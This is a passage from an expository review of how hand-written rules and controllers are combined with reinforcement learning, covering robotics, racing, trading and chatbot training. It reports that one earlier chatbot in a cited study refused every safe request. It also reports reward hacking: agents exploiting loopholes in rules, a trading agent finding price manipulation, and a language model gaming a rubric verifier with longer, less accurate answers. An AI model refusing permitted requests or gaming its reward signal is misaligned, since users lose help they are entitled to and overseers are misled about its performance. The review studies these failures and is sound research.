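The controller could help simply by leading the agent to useful experience. To test this, Silver and colleagues let another agent use the controller only for some of its exploratory actions. This agent generally performed about midway between residual learning and learning from scratch. In the noisy hook task, it achieved almost nothing for five million steps, while the residual agent quickly reached 80%. Better exploration therefore explains only part of the benefit. Learning a correction also seems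 easier than learning the whole task. All five controllers were roughly right, though, so the tests don't show how well the method works with one that is badly wrong.

Recent work has extended the idea. *Residual MPC* (2025) adds a learned correction to a walking robot's model-predictive controller, which plans ahead using a model of the robot. In *Res-HIL* (2026), a person intervenes where the existing policy fails. The network learns corrections from these interventions, so the robot has less to discover by trial and error.

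### Mixing the two in fixed proportions

Cheng, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Control Regularization for Reduced Variance Reinforcement Learning*, take a weighted average of the two outputs instead of a sum:

u = u_learned / (1 + λ) + λ · u_prior / (1 + λ)

The weight λ is zero or more, and a higher value gives the controller a larger share of the mixture. Cheng and colleagues wanted to make training more reliable, because the same algorithm can succeed with one seed and fail with another. They also provided the standard analysis of the mixture's benefits and drawbacks.

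Blending in the controller lowers the policy's variance. Each training update relies on a limited sample of experience, so different runs produce different networks. The controller is the same in every run, and the mixture multiplies the network's output by 1/(1 + λ). For a given amount of noise in the updates, the variance of the policy is therefore multiplied by 1/(1 + λ)².

Blending can bias the final policy, leaving it some distance from the best one. If the network learns the best policy but the controller keeps its share of the blend, the bias is λ/(1 + λ) times the distance between the controller and the best policy.

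| λ | Learned share | Variance divided by | Bias, as a share of the controller's distance from the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% | 4 | Up to 50% |
| 4 | 20% | 25 | Up to 80% |
| 9 | 10% | 100 | Up to 90% |

Suppose λ is 4 and the controller accelerates a car at 2 m/s² when 1 would be best. If the network outputs 1, the car accelerates at 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 1.8, which leaves 80% of the controller's error. If the network outputs 1.5 in another training run, the car accelerates at 1.9. The difference between the two runs is five times smaller in the car's acceleration than in the network's output, so the variance is 25 times smaller.

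These results describe the policy but not its reward, because the effect of a bias on reward depends on the traffic as well as on the bias's size. A large bias may barely lower the reward on an empty road, while even a small one may cause a crash in a tight gap.

### Whether the learned part can cancel the controller

The upper limit on bias comes from an assumption that the controller does not influence what the network learns. In the proof, the network converges to the best policy as if it were acting alone, and the mixture then adds the controller. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that this gives only an upper bound. In real training, the reward depends on the mixed action, so the network can learn to compensate. In the car example, an output of −3 gives 0.2 × (−3) + 0.8 × 2 = 1, the best acceleration. In general, the bias disappears if the network learns

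u_learned = (1 + λ) u_best − λ u_prior

Compensation may offset some of the gain in reliability, because the network has to change its output by 5 to change the car's acceleration by 1, and these larger outputs may vary more between runs.

The network can compensate fully for the controller only if its output range is wide enough. In the cart-pole task that Cheng and colleagues used, the force on the cart lies between −10 and 10. If the network has to stay within the same limits and the controller pushes with a force of 10, the combined force can't go below 6 when λ = 4. If the best force is lower than that, the agent can't apply it however long it trains. The weight is then a hard constraint on the policy, whereas with an unlimited network output it only makes some policies harder to learn.

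The proof also measures distance by total variation, which doesn't fit the method. Total variation compares the probabilities that two policies give to each action, and the proof averages the probabilities of the network and the controller, whereas the method averages their actions. If the controller always chooses 2 and the best policy always chooses 1, their weighted average of 1.8 is an action that neither ever takes, so by this measure it is as far from the best policy as possible. The 80% limit does hold for the size of the action, as in the car example.

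Johannink and colleagues found that a learned correction can cancel a constant error in the robot's commands. In the simulated block task, the hand-written controller's performance fell sharply as this error grew, while the residual agent's average return stayed about the same. Training on the real robot also succeeded despite such an error.

The ability to cancel a controller is a drawback if the controller is there for safety. Cheng and colleagues limit it by treating the learned part as a disturbance that a robust controller has to withstand. They prove that the system will settle within a certain distance of its target state:

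R = [ k₁ D + k₂ C / (1 + λ) ] / σ

D is the largest error in the designer's model of the system, and C is the largest permitted difference between the controller's output and the network's. A more robust controller has a higher σ, and k₁ and k₂ are constants. Raising λ from 4 to 9 halves the second term but does not correct errors in the model. The guarantee requires a finite C, so the network's output can differ from the controller's only by a limited amount. It also applies only in the region where the controller can stabilise the system. In the cart-pole simulations, the system stayed closer to its target as λ rose.

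### Tests with three imperfect controllers

Cheng and colleagues tested the mixture on three tasks, mainly with DDPG, a learning algorithm for continuous actions.

| Task | Controller | Main weakness | Seeds per setting | Best fixed λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a cart | Robust controller based on a simple model | About 60% error in the model's masses and lengths | 6 | About 4 |
| Follow another car | Accelerates hard or brakes hard to keep its distance from the cars in front and behind | Wastes fuel | 6 | About 5 |
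| Drive a simulated racing car | Simple feedback rules for steering, acceleration and braking | Slow laps | 5 | An intermediate value, though an adaptive weight did better |

The car-following test used recordings of cars on an eight-mile stretch of public road. The agent controlled the fourth car in a line of five for ten seconds at a time, and lost reward for using fuel or getting too close to neighbouring cars.

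In the first two tasks, a small λ gave poor and unreliable results because the agent had too little experience to search the wide range of policies it allowed. A very large λ gave steady results, but the agent could improve little on the controller. The best fixed weights gave the controller about 80% of the action. PPO and a related algorithm, TRPO, showed the same pattern. Neither algorithm could complete a lap of the racing track without the controller, so Cheng and colleagues left them out of that test.

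Five or six seeds are enough to show that the mixture outperformed DDPG alone, but they give only a rough estimate of how much results vary between runs. The reported variance also pools all episodes from all runs, so it includes changes in performance within a run and doesn't directly test the predicted factor of 1/(1 + λ)². The best weights depend on the amount of training, and a later section covers how rules become less valuable with more data.

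### A weight that falls as confidence grows

A fixed weight gives the controller the same share in a familiar situation as in a new one. Cheng and colleagues also tried a weight that depends on how well the critic predicts the return. The critic's prediction error is

δ = r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

and the weight is

λ(s) = λ_max (1 − e^(−C|δ|))

C, which is not the C in the stability bound, sets how strongly the weight responds to the error. The system uses the previous step's error because calculating the current one requires the next state. With λ_max = 10 and C = 1, an error of 0.1 gives a weight of about 0.95, so the network controls about half of the action. An error of 1 raises the weight to about 6.3 and reduces the network's share to 14%.

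In the racing task, this adaptive weight produced the fastest laps, well ahead of both the controller and DDPG alone. It also performed well in the other two tasks, with low variance.

Prediction error is an imperfect measure of confidence, however. A critic can accurately predict that a bad policy will earn little, which would give that policy more control. When rewards are random, the error stays high even after the critic has learned everything it can. *Contextualized Hybrid Ensemble Q-learning* (2024) instead estimates confidence from how closely the estimates of several critics match. Critics that have learned enough about a situation should give similar estimates of its average return, even when individual rewards are unpredictable.

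### Using the rule only at the start

A designer can also use the controller as a teacher and withdraw it during training. *Bootstrapping Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Policies for Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) studied a simulated car stuck behind two slow vehicles on a highway. To escape, the car has to slow down, move into the other lane behind the second vehicle and then overtake. These moves earn little reward at first, so a standard SAC agent never discovered them. A car following a simple hand-written rule escaped every time but drove cautiously.

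Zhang and colleagues used the rule in two ways:

- They recorded 200 drives by the rule and mixed them with the agent's own experience. The recordings made up 60% of the training data at first and none after 1,000 episodes. Each recorded action carried a bonus of 2 points.
- They penalised the agent when its action probabilities differed from those of the rule. For this comparison, the rule's chosen action had a probability of 90% and the other eight actions shared the remaining 10%. Without that 10%, the penalty for any other action would have been infinite.

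| Agent | Escaped | Average total reward | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule alone | 100% | 24.7 | 0% |
| SAC alone | 0% | 21.3 | 0% |
| SAC with the penalty | 0% | 26.8 | 0% |
| SAC with the recordings | 100% | 36.7 | 5% |
| SAC with both | 100% | 44.9 | 0% |

The combined agent earned almost twice as much reward as its teacher. The penalty alone did not help the agent escape, even though it pulled the agent towards a rule that always escaped. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the penalty restricted exploration too much. The recordings contained complete escapes and the reward that followed, which a penalty on single actions can't provide.

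The strength of the penalty depends on SAC's exploration setting, which the algorithm adjusts automatically, so the penalty doesn't follow a fixed schedule. The test traffic resembled the training traffic, and no cars approached from behind, so a collision rate of zero is weak evidence of safety on a normal road. Zhang and colleagues don't say how many training runs the averages cover.

Writing a rule into the network's starting weights leaves even less of it in place during training. In Silva and Gombolay's decision-tree networks, each yes-or-no test becomes a smooth function such as

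p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

For the cart-pole rule, x is the cart's distance to the right of the centre and p is the initial probability of pushing left. A larger tree weights each branch's recommended action by the probability of reaching that branch. *Neural-encoding Human Experts' Domain Knowledge to Warm Start Reinforcement Learning* (2019) contrasts this approach with an earlier method, DJINN, which takes a network's layout from a tree learned from data. The hand-written tree sets the network's layout and initial behaviour, and needs no labelled data.

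A residual agent whose correction starts at zero also begins by copying its controller. That controller stays in place throughout training, whereas training can erase a controller that exists only in the network's starting weights. When Cheng and colleagues first trained the network to imitate the controller in the cart-pole task and then removed the controller, the results were worse and varied more between runs than with the mixture of the two.

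### Penalties that stay in place

An imitation penalty that never fades pulls the agent towards its teacher's actions even after the agent has found better ones. Suppose the value of an action falls with the squared distance from the best action, and the penalty rises with the squared distance from the teacher's action. If value and penalty have equal weight, the agent scores highest by choosing an action halfway between the best action and the teacher's.

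This penalty resembles a mixture with λ = 1. Cheng and colleagues prove that their mixture is the best compromise between staying close to the learned action and staying close to the controller. But a network in a mixture can exaggerate its output to offset the controller, whereas it can't offset a penalty this way, because the penalty applies to the action the agent finally takes. When Cheng and colleagues trained a cart-pole agent with the penalty instead of the mixture, it performed worse and its results still varied widely.

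A robot experiment with human corrections suggests the same thing. *ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a robot arm on five tasks, starting from 20 human demonstrations of each, and let people take over when the robot made a mistake. The agent is free to choose whichever action it values most within a "fence" around actions similar to those people have taken. Outside the fence, the method lowers an action's value according to its distance from a reference action learned from the human data.

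The hardest task was laying two branches of a cable in their slots. After about 70 minutes of training, the agent succeeded in 90% of attempts without help. A second agent had the same fence and also a constant penalty for differing from the reference action. It reached only 45% and still needed human control for 11.3% of its steps. Luo and colleagues trained each version only once, so luck could account for part of the difference.

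The reference policy succeeded in 65% of trials, so the penalised agent did worse than the policy it was supposed to imitate. One possible reason is that a compromise between two good actions can be a bad one. If a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, steering halfway between the two takes it straight into the obstacle.

Even a fence can be too restrictive. It raised success on the cable task by 18.3 percentage points, but removing it on a gear-fitting task raised success from 95% to 100% and halved the average time. Luo and colleagues suggest that the gear task needed only small adjustments, so the fence did little to guide exploration, and that inconsistent human corrections may also have hurt performance.

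### Limiting when a rule applies

A rule can also do harm if its condition is too broad. In *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning*, Golivand, Shindo and colleagues (2025) used a simplified version of the Atari game Kangaroo, in which a kangaroo climbs ladders to reach its young. They gave the agent the advice "whenever you are on a ladder, go up", and raised the estimated value of going up above that of every other action. The agent learned to climb down so that it could climb up again.

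The error reinforces itself. Climbing down leads to a place where going up has an inflated value, so ordinary learning also raises the value of climbing down. The method then raises the value of going up above this new level. A potential function would have avoided this loop, because climbing down would have cancelled the reward for climbing up.

The paper's results are less clear than this example. In the version without enemies, the advice alone did not reduce the agent's agreement with three reference rules. Agreement fell to two out of three only when the researchers combined the advice with reward shaping.

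In Golivand and colleagues' main method, the agent asks for advice only when it is uncertain, meaning that it gives several actions similar probabilities. During training, the agent follows the advice with a probability that the designer can reduce over time. The adviser can also state which facts matter. In the submarine game Seaquest, for example, the advice to surface depends only on whether oxygen is low, not on where the divers are. With at most five questions allowed, an agent that was also told which facts mattered earned an average return of 110 after 300,000 steps, compared with 40 for one told only which action to take. In Kangaroo, the returns were 55 and 51. The paper doesn't report how much the returns varied, and the games contained fewer dangers than the originals.

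*Solving Complex Sequential Decision-Making Problems by Deep Reinforcement Learning with Heuristic Rules* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) adds a rule to the reward for River Raid, a game in which the player flies a fighter jet. Shooting a fuel depot earns 80 points, but flying over it refuels the jet. An ordinary agent learned to shoot the depots and soon ran out of fuel. The rule takes away 80 points for shooting a depot and gives 80 for flying over it, but only when the tank is less than 60% full.

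With this rule, the agent's average score rose to about 8,000 after 90 to 100 million steps, while the ordinary agent never scored much above 5,000. Nguyen and colleagues do not make clear whether the scores include the extra points for refuelling, so the true gain may be smaller. They chose the 60% threshold by intuition and did not test others.

### Trying several rules and dropping the worst

Designers often don't know which version of a rule is right. A film service may want varied recommendations, but this could mean three genres in the last five films or two in the last ten. Mu, Theocharous and colleagues (2022), in *Constraint Sampling Reinforcement Learning*, let the agent try several versions:

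1. People write a set of candidate constraints, each of which lists the permitted actions in every situation. The set can include the option of having no constraint.
2. The program creates a separate learner for each candidate.
3. Before each episode, it picks the learner with the highest score. The score is the learner's average return so far plus a bonus for having been used rarely.
4. The chosen learner acts for one episode. The program stores the experience, and every learner trains on the steps that its own constraint permits.
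5. The program then decides whether to remove the learner it has just used. It does so if the learner's value estimates have almost stopped changing, another learner has a higher average return, and a looser constraint remains that permits everything the removed one did.

The bonus in step 3 is √(log t / n), where t is the number of episodes so far and n is the number of times the program has used that learner. Suppose that after 100 episodes, one learner has averaged 0.6 over 50 episodes and another has averaged 0.4 over 10. Their scores are about 0.90 and 1.08, so the program tries the second one again.

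The last condition in step 5 protects against removing a good constraint too early, because the best policy that constraint allowed is still available under the looser one. Mu and colleagues also prove that, if the learners converge suitably, the program will eventually use at least one learner that permits the best policy more often than it uses any learner that rules that policy out. The method is unsuitable for safety rules because it tries looser constraints by design, and a rule that must always hold needs a mask or a filter instead.

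Mu and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks, with 20 to 200 seeds per task. The last two columns show how many episodes the other methods needed to reach 97% of the best return, as a multiple of the number this method needed.

| Task | Source of the constraints | Choosing between learners but never removing any | No constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose algebra exercises for a student | 13 charts of which skills to learn first | 4.5 | More than 20 |
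| Recommend films | 12 rules about variety | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Choose HIV treatments | 7 constraints based on the best policies for other patient groups | More than 20 | 15.3 |
| Land a spacecraft | 10 constraints based on simulated pilots of varying skill | 3.4 | 1.6 |

Constraints improved most on unconstrained learning in the algebra task, where the agent chose from 51 exercises and a good constraint could rule out many of them, while the spacecraft had only four actions. But using a single strict constraint was risky. An algebra agent limited to the strictest chart learned quickly but settled at a return well below the best.

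In the HIV task, every candidate constraint excluded the best policy, so the right choice was to use none. Removing learners mattered most here, because a program that never removed any kept returning to the poor constraints. The full method still learned much faster than an agent that was unconstrained from the start, probably because treatments suited to other patients were still fairly good and the unconstrained learner could train on the experience they produced.

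## Whether following the rule means deciding well by human judgement

Most experiments with hand-written rules measure how much reward the agent earns or how often it breaks the rule. Far fewer ask people whether the agent acted well. It helps to keep three measures apart:

- Compliance is how closely the agent's actions satisfy the rule as written.
- The task's return is what the agent earns from the task itself, leaving out any reward for following the rule.
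- Human judgement is what people who understand the task think of the agent's decisions.

An agent can satisfy one standard and fail another. An agent controlling a battery can follow its rule by collecting charging bonuses and still lose money. A trading agent can make money in a way that regulators forbid. A racing agent can avoid every collision that its rules count as its fault, while race judges still want it disqualified.

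### A profitable round trip that moves the price

Buying a share tends to push its price up, and selling tends to push it down. A trader may be able to exploit this by buying in small steps, which raises the price, and then selling everything at once. Economists call this price manipulation if the trader starts and ends with no shares and expects to profit purely from moving the price. In *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026) tested whether a DDPG agent would find such a trade in a simulated market.

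In their model, a trade of v shares permanently moves the market price by

θ |v|^δ

When δ is below 1, a trade four times as large moves the price less than four times as much. The trader also gets a slightly worse price per share on each order, by κ dollars times the number of shares in the order.

In an invented example, θ = 1, δ = 0.5 and κ = 0.30. Trading one share moves the price by $1, and trading four together moves it by $2. A trader buys four shares one at a time and then sells them together.

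| Trade | Market price before the trade | Price per share for the trader | Cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy 1 | $100 | $100.30 | −$100.30 |
| Buy 1 | $101 | $101.30 | −$101.30 |
| Buy 1 | $102 | $102.30 | −$102.30 |
| Buy 1 | $103 | $103.30 | −$103.30 |
| Sell 4 | $104 | $102.80 | +$411.20 |
| Total | | | +$4.00 |

The profit depends on small trades moving the price more per share than large ones. If every share moved the price by 50 cents, selling four would still lower it by $2, but the four purchases would raise it only to $102. The same round trip would then lose $1.

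The DDPG agent's only rule was to end each episode without any shares. This ensured that the agent couldn't profit from holding shares while the market happened to rise. The agent observed only its holdings, the time and the current price. After 500 training episodes of 21 steps each, it bought for 20 steps and sold everything in the last one.

In 1,000 test runs at medium volatility, the agent earned an average of 0.0005 in the model's units of cash (p = 0.01). It earned the same at low volatility but made no reliable profit at high volatility. Tsaknaki and colleagues compared it with a method that was given the correct form of the market model and estimated only its parameters. At medium volatility, this method lost an average of about 0.26 when fitted to 500 sample trades and earned about 0.0001 when fitted to 5,000. At low volatility, it did better than the agent when fitted to 5,000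 trades.

The reward formula makes it less certain that the agent worked out the scheme from its profits. As printed, the formula adds the value of each purchase to the reward, although a purchase costs money. When Tsaknaki and colleagues reversed the sign, the agent sold first and bought back at the end. So the formula seems to have set the direction of the trade, and the rule that the agent end with no shares then forced it to complete the round trip. The agent did have to learn to keep its trades small. It could trade up to 15 units, but under the study's equations, buying the same amount at each of the 20 steps pays only if each purchase is below about 0.14 units.

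Another simulation produced a similar pattern with a different training method. In *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets* (2026), an evolutionary search trained a network with only 162 parameters. The network learned to repeatedly accumulate shares, push the price and sell out, earning an average return of 50% across 20 test runs.

Nobody asked people to rate these trades, so the case against them rests on existing standards of market conduct, which the reward left out. Tsaknaki and colleagues suggest adding an explicit no-manipulation constraint, but they don't write or test one. It would be harder to write than the rule about ending with no shares. A cap on order size would not stop the purchases in the example, because they are already small. A ban on buying and selling the same share within a short period would stop the scheme,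 but it would also prevent an honest pairs trader from closing a position once the spread had narrowed. Human regulators can consider what a trader intended, but intent has no clear meaning for an agent that only maximises a reward.

### How Sony revised its rules for fair racing

In 2020 and 2021, Sony AI made the best-documented attempt to write rules that satisfy human judges, when it trained an agent called Gran Turismo Sophy to race against leading players of the video game Gran Turismo. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) explains that this was difficult because stewards, the referees of motor racing, accept a little accidental contact between cars and punish other contact, depending on the context. The data the agent received from the game showed when two cars had touched, but not who was to blame.

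The reward was a hand-tuned sum of several terms. The agent earned reward for progress along the track and for gaining on opponents, and lost it for leaving the track, hitting walls, sliding and colliding with other cars. At least one of these rules improved performance as well as conduct. Without the penalty for leaving the track, the agent left it more often and was also slower.

The collision penalties were the hardest part. Sony AI's *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) describes how they changed.

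| Penalty | Resulting behaviour |
|---|---|
| Any collision, whoever caused it | Sometimes braked too cautiously near other cars or gave way to them |
| The same, but very large | Pulled over, let the other cars pass and then drove alone |
| Only collisions that hand-written tests blamed on the agent | Pushed opponents out of the way and blocked them aggressively |
| A small penalty for any collision, plus larger ones for serious cases | Raced competitively with few infractions |

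The team had too few labelled collisions to train a program to assign blame, so it wrote the tests by hand after talking to stewards. The agent found loopholes in every version. About a week before a public race in July 2021, testers at Polyphony Digital, the game's developer, warned that stewards would disqualify the agents for poor sportsmanship.

The final version added a penalty for running into the car in front, proportional to the square of the difference in speed. The penalty for hitting a car that was 20 km/h slower was therefore four times as large as for hitting one 10 km/h slower. On the fastest track, a further penalty covered collisions that were probably the agent's fault, such as sideswiping an opponent on a straight. The small penalty for any contact covered collisions that the other penalties missed.

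This final rule described stewards' judgements less accurately, since it also punished an agent that someone else had hit, but it produced driving that they liked better. A likely reason is that training searches for situations where the agent earns more reward by violating the intent of a rule. A detailed test of blame may fit the collisions that people have already seen but fail on new ones that the agent learns to cause, while a simpler rule leaves fewer such gaps.

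The wording of the rule was only part of the solution. A penalty for any collision had made the early agents timid, but later agents drove better and had trained against a better mix of opponents. Even with the final penalties, agents that trained only against the game's built-in drivers caused many collisions, while those that trained against aggressive opponents learned to keep away from other cars.

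When Wurman and colleagues removed either the penalty for any contact or all the collision penalties, test drivers and stewards found the resulting agents much too unsportsmanlike. In the July race, the agents received two collision infractions and a warning, while the human team received one infraction. The agents lost by 86 points to 70. By October the researchers had also enlarged the network and improved the training, and the agents won 104–52. In the last race that day, the agents received two penalties for excessive contact, while the human drivers received one penalty and two warnings. These counts are too small to rank the two teams' conduct, but they suggest it was roughly similar.

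### Later racing agents and a simpler test of sportsmanship

More recently, researchers have tried to automate writing the rules. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, asked a language model to write reward functions from an instruction to win races while obeying the rules and "maintaining good sportsmanship". In each of four rounds, the system trained several agents, and a vision-language model picked the best. One of the researchers then commented on its driving, and the language model used the comments to revise the reward.

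Because expert judges are expensive, Ma and colleagues measured sportsmanship by the time an agent spent touching other cars or outside the track. An agent passed if it did no worse on either count than the worst of five Sophy agents. With human comments, all ten final agents passed, and three placed better on average than Sophy. When a language model supplied the comments, only three of the ten passed.

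Contact time is itself a written rule used in place of human judgement. It doesn't account for who was to blame for a contact, and it leaves out cases where an agent blocks an opponent without touching them. A low contact time therefore doesn't guarantee that stewards would approve of the agent's behaviour.

Ma and colleagues also asked ten people who knew the game to compare pairs of agents. The people agreed with one another 78.5% of the time, and the vision-language model agreed with them almost as often, at 74.1%. Because people disagreed on about one pair in five, no rule could match all of their judgements.

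Sony's researchers have since trained an agent to race from camera images, without exact data on the positions of other cars. In *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo* (2025), it matched or beat a human champion but spent more time in contact with other cars than the champion did. Sophy is now a regular opponent in the commercial game. According to Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026), the team trained a 2025 version to show more sportsmanship and aimed to give both beginners and experts an enjoyable race. Driving that meets this standard might not satisfy stewards at a championship, and the reverse is also possible.

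### Written rules for a chatbot's refusals

Chatbots raise a similar problem, because a good refusal depends on both content and tone. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) trained OpenAI chatbots with a written policy. Under the policy, a chatbot should apologise briefly and decline without a lecture if someone asks for help with a crime. It should answer harmless questions that only sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a running computer program.

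The researchers broke the policy into propositions, which are yes-or-no statements about a response, such as "it contains a short apology", "it criticises the user" and "it provides at least part of what the user asked for". Rules then rank the combinations. When the chatbot should refuse a request, a polite refusal ranks highest, a judgemental refusal ranks lower, and a response with the forbidden content ranks lowest.

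During training, a language model estimates the probability φ that each proposition is true of a response. The total reward is

R = R_help + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

where R_help is the score from a reward model that learned only what people find helpful. A program chooses the weights w so that, as far as possible, each response scores at least one point more than any response ranked below it. If the helpfulness model gives 3 points to instructions for a crime and 1 point to a polite refusal, the rules have to favour the refusal by at least 3 points.

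For the human comparison, members of the research team judged responses to 283 safe and 70 unsafe requests without knowing which chatbot had written each response.

| Training | Responses without unsafe content | Safe requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Helpfulness and human-labelled safety data | 100% | 84.7% |
| Helpfulness and written rules | 97.3% | 97.0% |

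The rules gave the best balance, and the researchers needed only 518 hand-labelled responses to tune the instructions for the grading model. But the judges knew the policy well and applied it, so the comparison measures how well the chatbots followed the policy, not whether users would endorse it.

A single measure of compliance can be misleading. An earlier chatbot in the same project, trained on human-labelled data, achieved a perfect safety score but also refused every safe request in the evaluation. Only about a third of the training examples for safe requests included a refusal as a bad answer, so the reward model scored needless refusals almost as highly as helpful answers.

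Human ratings are not always a sound standard either, because people might judge differently with more information. Some annotators preferred responses about self-harm that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped people in other countries. They might well have changed their minds if someone had pointed this out.

### Better rubric scores and worse answers

Mu, Helyar and colleagues expected their method to be harder to apply to subjective tasks, such as writing a good essay. Developers now often use rubrics to train language models on such tasks. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for judging the answer to one question. A second language model, called the verifier, decides which criteria the answer meets, and the reward is the combined weight of those criteria divided by the total weight.

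Suppose a rubric for a question about fever gives 5 points for covering warning signs, 3 for drinking enough fluids and 2 for mentioning a common medicine. An answer that covers only the first two gets 8 of the 10 points, a score of 0.8, and adding a sentence about the medicine raises the score to 1. The score stays at 1 even if the answer also contains three false statements that the rubric doesn't mention.

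Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small language model this way on medical and scientific questions. Their rubrics came from a largely automated collection, so not all of them are strictly hand-written rules, but they work the same way. Three stronger AI models from different companies checked the results.

Some of the apparent progress came from mistakes by the verifier. The share of newly earned medical criteria that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training with a weak verifier, but stayed between 15% and 21% with a strong one. The weak verifier sometimes accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, credited claims that the answer never stated, or accepted passages on roughly the right topic.

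A better verifier did not solve the whole problem. The stronger models compared answers from before and after training with the strong verifier. With the medical rubrics in front of them, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubrics, they preferred the original model on 78.4%. These are the changes in their ratings on a seven-point scale when they judged without a rubric:

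| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

Mahmoud and colleagues point to what the rubrics rewarded. About 90% of the weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% was for being correct or leaving something out. Listing what a good answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could go wrong. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, and more of those claims were false. This explanation fits the data, but the researchers did not test it by changing the balance of the rubrics.

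The judges in this experiment were AI models. They agreed with human experts on individual criteria about as well as the experts agreed with one another, but the researchers did not check the models' overall preferences against people's. The researchers also trained each version only once. The results are good evidence that a rubric score and a general assessment can move in opposite directions, but weaker evidence about what patients or doctors would prefer.

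*Rubric Dropout* (2026) also reports that an independent quality score rises, peaks and then falls while the training score keeps improving. Its remedy is to randomly omit some criteria at each training step, so that the model can't rely on one fixed template. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faults in the rubrics before training starts. Sony's small penalty for any contact suggests adding a few broad penalties for bad answers, such as one for any false statement. That would work only if the verifier could recognise false statements reliably.

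### Copying people's habits or stating their standards

A rule can also describe how people actually behave. In *Incorporating Cognitive Biases into Reinforcement Learning for Financial Decision-Making*, Liu He (2026) gave a trading agent two habits that psychologists have found in investors. One is loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss about twice as strongly as an equal gain. The agent's reward is the change in its portfolio's value, with any loss multiplied by a number λ. With λ = 2, losing $10 gives a reward of −20, while gaining $10 still gives 10.

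The other habit is overconfidence after success. The agent tries random actions with probability

ε = ε₀ exp(−β max(0, r̄))

where r̄ is its average recent reward. With ε₀ = 0.1 and β = 1, an average reward of 1 lowers the probability from 10% to 3.7%, and a run of losses leaves it at 10%. The formula makes a successful agent surer of its current policy. It doesn't make the agent take larger positions, which is part of what people usually mean by overconfidence in trading.

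Liu He tested loss aversion with table-based Q-learning on 200 days of artificial prices. Multipliers of 1.5 and 2 did not consistently improve the results, and multipliers of 2.5 and 3 made them worse. The paper gives no separate results for overconfidence, so its effect remains unknown.

The test could hardly have shown a benefit, because the prices followed a random walk, in which past prices do not help predict the next change. The best loss-averse policy here is to own nothing. If a share is equally likely to rise or fall by $1, holding it with λ = 2 gives an average reward of −0.50. The agents with high multipliers evidently did not learn to avoid holding shares. Their poor result may also be partly due to the scoring, since the paper uses the same symbol for rewards and investment returns and does not make clear whether the scores include the multiplier.

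A rule that copies behaviour needs a different test from a rule that states a standard. A researcher would compare the agent's decisions with records of human trades to see whether it trades like a person, but would ask investors whether they approve of those decisions after thinking them over to see whether it trades well by human standards. Liu He measured profit and the Sharpe ratio, which don't show either.

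The same formula can be used to copy how people behave or to reflect how they would want to decide. Few investors who trade too much after a lucky month would want a program to copy the habit. But someone about to retire may have good reason to give losses extra weight, and would then endorse a loss-averse reward. For that person, λ should depend on how much they can afford to lose, not on the average from psychological experiments. The same distinction applies in racing, where the stewards penalised the human champions too, so an agent that copied the champions exactly would also have copied their fouls.

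## When hand-written structure helps and when learning does better without it

A rule that expresses exactly what its designers meant can still hold an agent back if the agent could have learned something the designers didn't know. AI researchers have long disagreed about how often this happens. The question matters most to designers who expect more data or faster computers later, because a rule that helps a small agent today may limit a larger one.

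### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, draws an argument against built-in knowledge from 70 years of AI research. It has four steps:

1. Researchers often build their own knowledge into their programs.
2. This always helps in the short term.
3. In the long run, progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge can even prevent further progress.
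4. The breakthroughs eventually come from search and learning, which can use ever more computing power.

The chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook programs built on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract.

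Few people would dispute the first step, but the second is too strong because hand-written rules can do harm from the start. In the four-room maze described earlier, agents with an added reward written by people succeeded less often than agents without one.

The third step is the most contested. Sutton supports it by arguing that built-in knowledge complicates a method in ways that make extra computing power harder to use, and that working on it takes time away from general methods. Another reason is that some rules exclude the best policy. But the evidence is a list of fields chosen because general methods won there, so it can't show how often built-in knowledge remains useful.

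The fourth step assumes that computing power keeps getting cheaper. For a learning agent, it also assumes that more computing power brings more experience. That is true in chess, where a faster computer can play more games, but not for daily share prices, which arrive at the same rate however fast the computer is. A simulator can generate more price data, but people write it, so its assumptions are hand-written knowledge too.

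The usual reply is that building in knowledge does no harm if it describes the problem correctly. Sutton accepts part of this, noting that modern vision networks still use convolution, which applies the same small filter everywhere in an image. A cat looks much the same wherever it appears in a photograph, so this design rules out few useful solutions.

Geffner (2021), in *Target Languages (vs. Inductive Biases) for Learning to Act and Plan*, proposes a middle course in which people choose a formal language and a program learns the content from data. For example, people might decide that every action has preconditions and effects, and the program would then learn that picking up an object requires an empty hand. Geffner agrees that writing all the content by hand does not scale.

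### Replacing hand-tuned settings in Atari games

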